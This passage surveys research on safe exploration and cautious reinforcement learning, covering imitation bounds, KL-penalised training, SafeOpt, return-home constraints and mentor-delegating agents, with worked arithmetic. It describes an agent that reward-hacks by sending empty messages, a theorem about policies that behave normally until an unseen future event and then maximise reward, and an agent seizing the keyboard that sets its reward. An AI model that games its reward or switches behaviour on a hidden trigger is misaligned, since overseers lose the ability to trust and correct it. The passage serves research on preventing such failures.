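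Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy always stays in the serious group, where w is the policy's prior probability. They also prove that queries become rare, in that the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite expected sum, though the number of queries may still be infinite. They bound the probability of any event over t steps by a quantity that goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does.

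The guarantees are numerically very weak. Suppose there are two actions, w is 1% and α is 0.0001, so that the true policy stays in the group with 99% probability. The limit on the sum of cubes is then about 5 × 10^15. An imitator could query every second for 150 million years without exceeding it. For a run of 100 steps, the general bound on bad events is informative only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below one divided by a number with about 1.6 million digits. The toy problem suggests that the imitator can do far better than these bounds, but that problem satisfied their main assumption, that the list includes the true policy. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is often unrealistic for a real demonstrator, and that they have no general advice on choosing α.

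### Maximising reward near an imitator

Pure copying gives an agent little chance to do better than its demonstrator. A common compromise is to maximise reward while staying close to an imitator, called the base policy. Developers have trained language models such as ChatGPT this way, with a base policy that imitates human text.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over behaviours x drawn from the agent's policy π, where π₀ is the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If an event has probability p under the base policy, the smallest KL divergence that makes it certain is ln(1/p) nats, so 10 nats is enough for an event with a chance of one in 22,000.

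If the agent maximises reward minus β times the divergence, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that its best policy is a reweighted version of the base policy:

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Behaviour that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible. But if β is 1, a one-in-a-million response that earns 10 more than all the others ends up with a probability of about 2%.

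Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting an agent's KL divergence from a base policy is an unreliable safeguard when that policy only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose a surgeon never makes a certain cut, but an imitator trained on limited data, though a good approximation of the surgeon, gives it a probability of 0.5%. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the surgeon, because the agent sometimes makes a cut that the surgeon never would.

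A careful imitator has to allow that the demonstrators might act differently in new situations, and an agent that maximises reward can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and favours those with short programs. For every model of the demonstrators, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the first message received in 2030, and maximises reward from then on. No data from before 2030 can distinguish the two, so their relative weight depends only on how much longer the second program is. If it is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and an agent can adopt its behaviour permanently with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats. The real difference in length would be larger, but it does not depend on how long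 the agent runs or how safe the demonstrators are.

The construction is similar to the red button that works on the fourth press. More data helps only by making the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. They worry about agents whose reward is imperfect, so that nearly maximizing it would be dangerous.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation. A second copy of Mixtral played the student, and a separate program set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies were. Instead of a penalty, the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

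When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silences the base model itself gave further silence a high probability. When allowed 10 nats, the agent was silent only part of the time. Another language model, comparing transcripts, rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Longer conversations with the same limit had less divergence per token, but silence was no less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence.

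Probably fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the 10-nat agent had likely moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. The experiment differs from the theorem in several ways, however. Silence is a simple behaviour that happened to earn a good reward, whereas the theorem concerns policies that are simple to describe because they maximise reward. The theorem's ideal imitator is also impossible to build, and the experiment produced a rude teacher rather than a catastrophe.

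Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious online imitator as the base policy. As long as the true policy is in its serious group, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, so an agent that stays within a budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to the real demonstrator. However, the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help, and nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of different models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophes are possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

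A large budget would be unsafe even if the agent had a perfect copy of the demonstrator. With 10 nats, an agent can turn something a surgeon does once in 22,000 operations into a certainty, or something the surgeon does once in 2 billion operations into a 50% chance.

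## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

An agent can improve on a trusted policy by exploring in small steps. It begins with a safe set, the states and actions that current evidence shows to be safe. It tests a point near the edge of this set, updates its estimates, adds any points that the result shows to be safe, and repeats. The designer has to assume a limit on how quickly safety can change between neighbouring points, because otherwise the agent could learn nothing about a point's neighbours by testing it.

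### Enlarging the safe set

Suppose a surgical robot is learning how fast it can move an instrument. Each speed has a safety margin, and harm begins when the margin falls below zero. The designer knows that the margin falls by at most 1 per unit of speed. At speed 0 the margin is 0.5, so every speed up to 0.5 must be safe. The robot tests 0.5 and measures a margin of 0.3, which extends the safe set by 0.3, to 0.8.

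If the true margin is 0.5 − 0.4 × speed, the robot continues like this:

| Speed tested | Margin measured | Safe set now reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 0.108 | 1.088 |

Harm begins at a speed of 1.25. Each test raises the robot's speed by 40% of the remaining gap, so the robot gets ever closer to this limit without crossing it. If its readings can be wrong by 0.1, it has to subtract 0.1 from each one and can never go faster than 1.0.

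The limit on the rate of change is a Lipschitz constant, written L. A new point x′ joins the safe set if some point x already in the set satisfies

(lower bound on the margin at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ 0

The safety guarantee holds only if L is large enough. If the designer had set L too low, at 0.2, the method would have certified every speed up to 2.5 as safe after the first reading, even though the true margin at 2.5 is −0.5.

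In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this loop into an algorithm, SafeOpt, which looks for the setting with the highest reward while keeping the reward of every test above a safety threshold. It models the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Given the measurements so far, the process estimates the reward at every setting, with a standard deviation that is smaller near settings already tested.

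Within the safe set, SafeOpt identifies the settings that might be the best and those that could enlarge the set if the result were good. It then tests the one whose result is most uncertain. A simpler version that always tested the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck, because it skipped poor settings at the edge of the set even when better ones lay beyond them.

SafeOpt must be given at least one safe setting, the safety threshold, the Lipschitz constant, the noise level and a bound on how irregular the reward function is. Sui and colleagues prove that, with this information, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every test is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can safely reach. The failure probability δ covers the whole run rather than each test separately, which is the guarantee a designer needs when a single mistake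 may be irreversible.

SafeOpt was tested on existing data, including muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode configuration can cause pain. A standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose a bad configuration, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations.

### The smoothness assumption

The proof requires very wide margins for error. SafeOpt takes its lower bound to be the estimate minus √β standard deviations, where

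β = 2B + 300 × γ × (ln(t/δ))³

Here B is the bound on the function's irregularity, t is the number of the test, and γ is how much t measurements could reveal about the function. Even if B is negligible and γ is only 1, √β is about 363 at the hundredth test for a δ of 5%, and a robot that allowed for errors of that many standard deviations would hardly explore.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its relatives replaced this multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. If the model is right, the true value at a given point has about a 2.3% chance of lying more than two standard deviations below the estimate. A robot that took this risk independently in each of 100 tests would have about a 10% chance of getting through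 them all.

Newer mathematical bounds largely solve this problem because they are only slightly wider than the rules of thumb. The bound B is a harder problem. It limits the function's norm in a "reproducing kernel Hilbert space". This norm measures how sharply the function varies by the standards of the chosen model. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no way to derive B from what they usually know about a machine. In their simulations, setting B too low led to significant safety violations.

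Their alternative, LoSBO, needs only a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement error to keep tests safe, as in the example of the surgical robot. The Gaussian process only helps to choose what to test, so a poor model can waste time without making any test unsafe. An engineer may be able to derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulator, but someone still has to judge whether it holds for the actual machine.

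Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate B from the measurements. Their program generates many random functions that fit the data and sets B near the top of the range of their norms. They used the method to tune a controller for a real inverted pendulum. Their safety proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Measurements from inside the safe set cannot confirm this, because they would look the same whether or not the true function drops sharply outside it.

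### Keeping a way back

Each SafeOpt test is a separate trial that does not change which tests are possible next. A mobile robot, however, can enter a place that is safe to stand in but impossible to leave, such as the floor of a steep crater.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) require that the agent be able to return home. The agent might be recalled at any moment, for instance because its fuel is running low. Its policy is safe at level 0.98 if some return policy would then bring it home with at least 98% probability. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

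They show that several simpler definitions fail:

- **Marking individual states and actions as safe.** Risk can build up with repetition. Crossing a patch of ice with a 1% chance of a fatal fall may be acceptable once but not 1,000 times.
- **Checking that every plausible environment has some way back.** Suppose the exit is upstairs in half of these environments and downstairs in the other half, and a wrong choice is final. The agent can be certain that an exit exists and still have only a 50% chance of getting out.
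- **Planning with an average of the plausible environments.** If a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, the average is a door that opens on half of all attempts. An agent that plans with this average expects to get through within ten attempts with a probability of 99.9%, when the real probability is 50%.

Deciding whether a policy that meets the full requirement exists is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every policy that meets this condition is safe, though it also excludes some safe policies. The guarantee also depends on the agent starting with a sound probability distribution over possible environments.

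They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured what the rover learned by the reduction in entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no required chance of coming back learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The rover that learned the most had to keep at least a 70% chance of coming back. Stricter requirements reduced learning, and a requirement of 100% was impossible to meet.

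*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds to SafeOpt the requirement that the agent be able to return. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a state only if the evidence shows that the state is safe and that the agent can both reach it and return from it through safe states. In addition to what SafeOpt needs, the agent must know exactly where each action leads and start from states connected to one another by safe routes. Because each action has only one possible outcome, the objection about repeated risks doesn't apply, and the agent can judge safety state by state.

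On a patch of simulated Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. Another that ignored the limit on slopes crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move. But Turchetta and colleagues replaced the multiplier from their theorem with a constant meant to keep each step safe, rather than the whole run. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration, and on a real planet they would have to do that without losing rovers.

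### Limits on expected cost

Many researchers describe safety with a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. The cost might be the damage a robot does in one episode. To stay within the limit while learning, the agent usually needs a strictly safe starting policy, with an expected cost below the limit by some margin.

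Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe a way that many algorithms use the margin between the starting policy's expected cost and the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the starting policy has an expected cost of 6, and no episode can cost more than 100. The agent can then try anything in about 4% of episodes if it follows the starting policy in the rest, because 0.96 × 6 + 0.04 × 100 is 9.76, which is under the limit. These algorithms must know the margin and the largest possible cost in advance.

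The same arithmetic shows a weakness of limits on expected cost. If a cost of 100 means the robot is destroyed, the agent meets its constraint with up to a 4% chance of destruction per episode.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), explores without these random gambles. The agent knows the reward and cost functions but not exactly how its actions affect the system. It works as follows:

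1. Before learning starts, the algorithm draws many possible versions of the system from a Gaussian process.
2. Before each episode, it adjusts any version that conflicts with the data collected so far.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in every version. The policy must also pass through situations that are uncertain enough to be informative.
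4. The agent runs this policy for one episode and adds the results to the data.
5. When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends and the agent adopts the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

The requirement in step 3 makes the agent explore for its own sake only when the most rewarding policy is not already informative.

The safety proof relies on at least one sampled version being close to the real system. If each sample had a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 samples would give a 95% chance that at least one was. The tightened limit allows for the remaining difference between that version and the real system. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the limit, and the agent finishes exploring after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is almost optimal among those it could reach safely.

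In return, the designer must supply a rough model of the system, a bound on that model's error (the same kind of bound as SafeOpt's B), and the level of random noise. There must also be a starting policy that is safe by a margin in every system the rough model allows.

Vignola and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The method stayed within the cost limit in every episode and achieved nearly optimal reward, whereas a version that checked safety only in the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. They used 30 samples, which by the arithmetic above would give only a 26% chance of a close match. The main tests also used a faster sampling procedure that the theorems do not cover, although a version closer to the theory also had no violations in these tasks.

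For harder tasks, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, which have no such guarantee. On five simulated benchmark tasks, with 25 runs each, this version stayed within the limit throughout training. They also used it to steer a real remote-controlled race car around an obstacle made of tyres. The car first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but mediocre policy, then practised for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It stayed within its safety limit and earned more reward than at the start.

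The limit for the race car allowed light contact with the tyres, so these results do not show that the method prevents a first serious accident. The method also requires a reset after each episode, which Vignola and colleagues acknowledge is hard to arrange in practice.

### Safe regions that small steps cannot connect

A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a policy halfway between the two hits it. An agent that starts with a policy of passing on the left can refine it indefinitely without discovering that the right side is faster. Sui and colleagues accept this limitation, so they compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can safely reach, not the best setting overall. Vignola and colleagues restrict their theorem in the same way.

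Sometimes two safe regions are separate only because the agent's measurements are imprecise. Suppose a narrow strip of safe settings joins them, with a safety margin of 0.05 at its lowest. An agent whose readings can be wrong by 0.1 will stop before that point, but one with more accurate readings may be able to cross. If the settings in between are harmful, better measurement does not help, and the agent needs separate evidence about the far side. A demonstration of a car passing on the right, for example, would give it a second place to start. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to look for the best policy overall.

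### Learning with only the option to abstain

Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that already has a policy for its task and only has to decide when to use it. At each step the agent receives an input, such as a patient's scan. It can commit (follow the policy) or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. It has no mentor to consult.

Inputs are lists of n numbers, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The origin represents a perfectly familiar input, and an input's distance from the origin measures how far out-of-distribution it is. The policy earns a positive reward at the origin, and the reward has a Lipschitz constant L, so similar inputs give similar rewards. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, because a successful operation does limited good while a disastrous one can outweigh any number of successes. A learner that abstains does not find out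 what committing would have earned.

Regret here is how much less reward the agent gets than it would by making the better choice for every input. The agent's choices do not affect which inputs arrive, so the comparison uses the same sequence of inputs.

Two impossibility results show why the agent needs caution and where caution stops being enough. The first concerns an agent that always commits at the first step, as many standard algorithms do in order to try every action once. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, and the inputs come from a distribution whose average distance is infinite. Abstaining would earn 0, so the agent's expected regret at the first step is at least

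L × (average distance) − 1 = ∞

Under the Cauchy distribution, for example, half of the inputs lie within a distance of 1, but larger distances become rarer so slowly that the average distance is infinite. If L is 1, inputs at distances from 10 to 100 add about 1.5 to the expected loss, and so does each further tenfold range. The agent can't avoid this infinite expected loss by waiting a fixed number of steps before committing blindly. However, the result depends on harm having no limit. If no input could be more than a million units away, the expected loss from the first step would be only about 8.

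The second result concerns inputs all far from the origin. Suppose the agent runs for T steps and every input is at distance T. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, it earns 1 − L × distance, which is 1 − LT for every input. The two worlds agree at the origin, and both satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can learn which world it is in only by committing, which may be disastrous. Until it commits, it sees the same thing in both worlds, so the probability p that it ever commits is the same in both. Its expected regret is then at least (1 − p) × T in the first world and p × (LT − 1) in the second. If L is 1 and T is 1,000, at least one of these is about 500 or more, whatever p is. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

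Liaw and Plaut's algorithm avoids the first problem by committing only within a trusted region around the origin. The region has radius ln T, where T is the number of steps, and is divided into small cells. In each cell, the algorithm commits until the results show that committing there is harmful, then abstains there permanently. For a run of 500,000 steps with one-dimensional inputs, the radius is about 13 and there are about 2,100 cells.

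SafeOpt tests a point only if even the worst plausible outcome is safe, whereas Liaw and Plaut's agent commits at least once in every cell it encounters, including harmful ones. The Lipschitz constant limits the loss from each mistake. In the example, that loss is at most about 13 if L is 1, and the agent has plenty of time to recover it over 500,000 steps. The guarantee suits financial losses better than deaths because, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, any error in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough.

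Leaving out constant factors, the expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers opportunities missed outside it. Both grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs, so the regret is sublinear. But progress can be slow. Even with one-dimensional inputs and L + σ² equal to 1, the first term is larger than T until about 25 million steps, and an agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most T. With ten-dimensional inputs, the exponent of T is already 11/12. The algorithm also needs to know L and σ in advance.

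In simulations with one-dimensional inputs, the algorithm did much better than this bound might suggest. Liaw and Plaut compared it with a standard algorithm for similar problems that ignores risk, over runs of up to 500,000 steps. Both did well when committing always earned 1. They also did well when the reward was 1 minus the distance and the inputs came from a normal distribution, which rarely produces distant ones. When the inputs came from a Cauchy distribution instead, the standard algorithm had enormous losses, while the cautious one learned to commit only near the origin.

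When the policy is in fact good everywhere, a cautious agent loses reward by not using it outside the trusted region. In a run of 500,000 steps, about 5% of Cauchy inputs fall outside that region, so the agent gives up roughly 24,000 of a possible 500,000 in reward.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is always harmless. This is reasonable for a surgical robot before an operation begins, since a surgeon can operate instead, but a robot that stops halfway through closing an artery may kill the patient.

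Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement is better suited to tasks in which no single action is always safe, because the learner needs only a way back to safety, which may take many actions. They describe how a beginner learns to fly a model helicopter. At first the pilot lifts it only slightly off the ground, so that switching off the motor still lands it safely. Higher up, switching off the motor would destroy the helicopter, so the pilot should climb only after learning to bring it down under power. A surgical robot could follow the same rule by starting a step only when it has a reliable way to finish the step or hand it over.

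This rule works only if there is a safe state to begin from. A patient who arrives with internal bleeding may die if the robot waits and may also die if it operates badly. If the robot has no evidence about whether waiting or operating is worse, it faces the Heaven or Hell problem again, with waiting as one of the two actions.

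## Asking a mentor when several models of the world remain possible

A robot that cannot tell whether waiting or operating is more dangerous can ask a mentor who knows. To need the mentor less over time, it must also work out what each answer implies for later decisions. A Bayesian agent can update its probabilities for possible models of the world after each answer and use its remaining uncertainty to decide when to ask again.

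### Delegating unless every hypothesis allows the action

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can hand over any single action to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The agent begins with N hypotheses, all equally likely. Each one specifies how the environment responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The agent then works as follows:

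1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it picks a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities.
2. At each step, it finds the action that would be best in the long run if this hypothesis were true.
3. It takes the action if, under every surviving hypothesis, the mentor might take it in this state. Otherwise it delegates, and the mentor acts.
4. It updates the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's choice.
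5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it has discarded the one it was following, it takes any action that passes the test in step 3 until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has two hypotheses, environment A and environment B. The mentor knows the way to Heaven and always takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B. Suppose the agent picks A and therefore wants to take action 1. The mentor would never take that action in B, so the agent delegates to the mentor. The mentor takes action 1, which rules out B, and the agent has solved the problem with one query.

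The test in step 3 works only if the mentor avoids traps. Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, and takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. According to the post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the framework had a stronger requirement that the optimal action be the mentor's most likely one.

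A sane mentor can be bad at the task, and the agent can then outperform it. For example, suppose a slot machine has ten arms, one of which always pays 1 while the others pay nothing. No arm is a trap, so a mentor that pulls arms at random is sane for any ε below 0.1, and it earns 0.1 per step on average. The agent learns from the mentor that all ten arms are safe and from the rewards which one pays. It can then pull that arm every time, whereas an agent that always delegated would keep earning 0.1 per step on average.

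Delegations become rare because each one is informative. When the agent delegates an action that its chosen hypothesis recommends, the mentor takes that action with probability above ε under the chosen hypothesis and never takes it under at least one other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, because the agent discards any that fall below that threshold. Watching the mentor therefore yields information on the order of ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N / (ηε).

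### How the guarantee scales

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy for the true environment, with each policy following its own sequence of states from the start. The discount factor is γ per step, and normalised regret lies between 0 and 1.

For a γ of 0.9999, the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead. With a suitable choice of T and η, and leaving out constants, the bounds are

normalised regret ≈ (1 − γ)^(1/4) = 0.0001^(1/4) = 0.1

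number of delegations ≈ (1 − γ)^(−1/4) = 10

So the agent would lose about a tenth of the maximum possible reward and ask for help about ten times. If it looked 10,000 times further ahead, its normalised regret would fall to 0.01 and it would ask for help 100 times.

Large constants weaken these guarantees. Apart from logarithmic factors, both bounds grow as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so doubling N makes them about 2.8 times as large. They also grow with the number of actions, with 1/ε and, for regret, with the losses from errors that the agent can recover from. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an ε of 0.1 and negligible losses from recoverable errors, the constants raise the bound on delegations from 10 to about 5,600 and the regret bound from 0.1 to about 8.2, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1. The regret bound becomes informative only when the agent looks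 more than about 46 million steps ahead, assuming that a further constant, which Kosoy does not calculate, is 1.

Discarding hypotheses can keep one far-fetched hypothesis from making the agent delegate for a very long time, but it also carries a risk. The agent may discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to η × (N − 1), and the test in step 3 then no longer protects it from traps. For ten hypotheses and an η of 1%, this probability could be as high as 9%.

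The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) states that Kosoy's models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". It also describes extensions that Kosoy left out of the paper. Under certain assumptions, the agent never lets anyone tamper with its rewards or its mentor's advice, because the mentor would avoid states where this happens, as it avoids other traps.

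Another extension covers emergencies like the patient with internal bleeding. If every minute of delay risks the patient's life, a surgeon who hesitates loses long-term value and is not sane by the original definition. The extension lets the agent prevent catastrophes that its mentor could not prevent alone. This matters because an agent would be of little use in an emergency if it needed a mentor who already handled every emergency perfectly.

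### Asking when there is much to learn

Kosoy's proof covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses. After showing that asymptotically optimal agents eventually try everything, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for environments where situations may never recur. Mentee considers every computable environment and a list of policies its mentor might be following. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward over all its models. It leaves exploration to the mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more.

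Cohen and colleagues measure what Mentee learns from a stretch of mentoring by information gain, the KL divergence of its later probabilities from its earlier ones. These probabilities cover both environments and mentor policies. Suppose two models are equally likely and the mentor's next step will reveal which is true. The true model's probability doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the information gain is 1 bit. If both models predict the same result, the expected gain is zero.

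The probability of asking is

Σ over m ≥ 1 and k < m of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (c/m) × V(m, k))

Here V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from the next m steps of mentoring, and c is a constant the designer chooses. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. In the example with 1 bit to gain, Mentee has a 5.6% chance of asking at its first step if c is 0.1.

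Mentee looks back k steps because it can learn some things only if the mentor acts for several steps in a row. If the mentor needs ten steps to reach the next room, Mentee may never find out what is there by deferring for single steps scattered over a day. The backward-looking terms make it likely enough that Mentee will keep deferring until the mentor has finished the whole sequence.

Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove that the value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, if Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded. As with asymptotic optimality, the two policies are compared from wherever Mentee has ended up, even if that is a trap.

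Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only when exploring. It could still destroy itself while maximising expected reward, because it treats its beliefs about the mentor and about the environment as independent. Suppose Mentee thinks a shortcut is probably good but might be fatal. If the mentor always avoids the shortcut, Mentee learns about the mentor's habits but nothing about the shortcut, and may then take it without asking. In Kosoy's framework, seeing the mentor avoid the shortcut can stop the agent from taking it.

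Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random while avoiding them. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents: BayesExp, Inq and one based on Thompson sampling, which acts for a while as though a randomly drawn model were true. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on only 6.7% of steps.

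The result shows that a mentor who knows only what to avoid can be enough. But it is weak evidence about harder problems, because Mentee knew what kinds of cell the grid could contain and its list of possible mentor policies included the true one.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces expected reward with a worst case to make the agent's own decisions safer as well. The agent adds world-models to a set, most likely first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds each policy's lowest value across the set, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

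Suppose a surgical robot has three models, and its usual technique has a value of 0.6 in all of them. A novel technique is better in two models and disastrous in the other:

| Model | Probability | Usual technique | Novel technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected value | | 0.6 | 0.828 |
| Worst case, β = 85% | | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Worst case, β = 95% | | 0.6 | 0 |

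At a threshold of 85%, the set contains only model 1, and the robot adopts the novel technique. At 95%, the set also includes model 2, and the robot keeps to its usual technique. An agent that maximised expected value would adopt the novel one. But if model 3 were the disastrous one instead of model 2, the robot would adopt the novel technique even at a threshold of 95%, because it ignores model 3 at any threshold below 98%.

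A pessimistic agent needs a mentor to find out about options that it won't try itself. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one world-model and one possible mentor policy at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the value X of that policy in that world-model. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is the agent's own worst-case value and Z is a random positive number, for instance between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever Y is 0, which means every option could be disastrous.

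In the example with the 95% threshold, suppose the robot is sure that its mentor would use the novel technique. The robot has a 92% chance of drawing model 1 or model 3, in which case X exceeds Y by 0.3. There is a 15% chance that Z is less than 0.3, so the robot defers with a probability of about 14%. If the mentor then uses the technique successfully, the result rules out model 2 and raises model 1's probability to about 98%, so the robot can use the technique itself.

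Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value is eventually at least as high as its mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. As with Mentee, they compare the two starting from the situations the agent has reached.

An agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The mentor's average reward is 0.75, while the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter argue informally, but have not tested, that an agent with a 99% threshold would outperform people on many tasks, because people often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

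### Events that have never happened

The main safety theorem concerns events without precedent. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a robot cutting a patient's facial nerve. Alongside the true world μ, the agent considers a world μ_E that behaves identically until E happens and gives no reward from then on. As long as E has not happened, the evidence fits both worlds equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If μ_E is in the agent's set, then causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will do something else, or let the mentor act if every option has a value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that

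P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the probability that the agent initially gives to μ_E.

The argument reverses the one about the red button, in which a pessimistic agent leaves an untried button alone because it might lead to Hell. Designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect within their limits on time and memory.

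The bound can call for extreme caution. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, then keeping the risk below 1% requires a threshold of at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first. The evidence would raise the probability of the true world and, in proportion, that of μ_E, so a lower threshold would be enough.

Pessimism might also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward at a keyboard. The agent could think its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or only on the number typed. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that took both seriously would expect little reward from doing so, because taking over would displease the operator, and the reward might depend on the operator's satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter stress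 that this argument is informal.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect without an explicit worst case. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It maximises ordinary expected value, and a mentor takes over whenever the highest value it can expect falls to −1 or below.

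If the agent thinks there is a probability p that it will earn −L forever, its expected value is at most

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − (L + 1) × p

With an L of 999, a p of 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will not be the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a fixed constant. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, E must happen at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can bring it about. But if K is 100, L must be above 10^30 even if C is 0. Their bound on how often the mentor must take over for safety grows in proportion to L.

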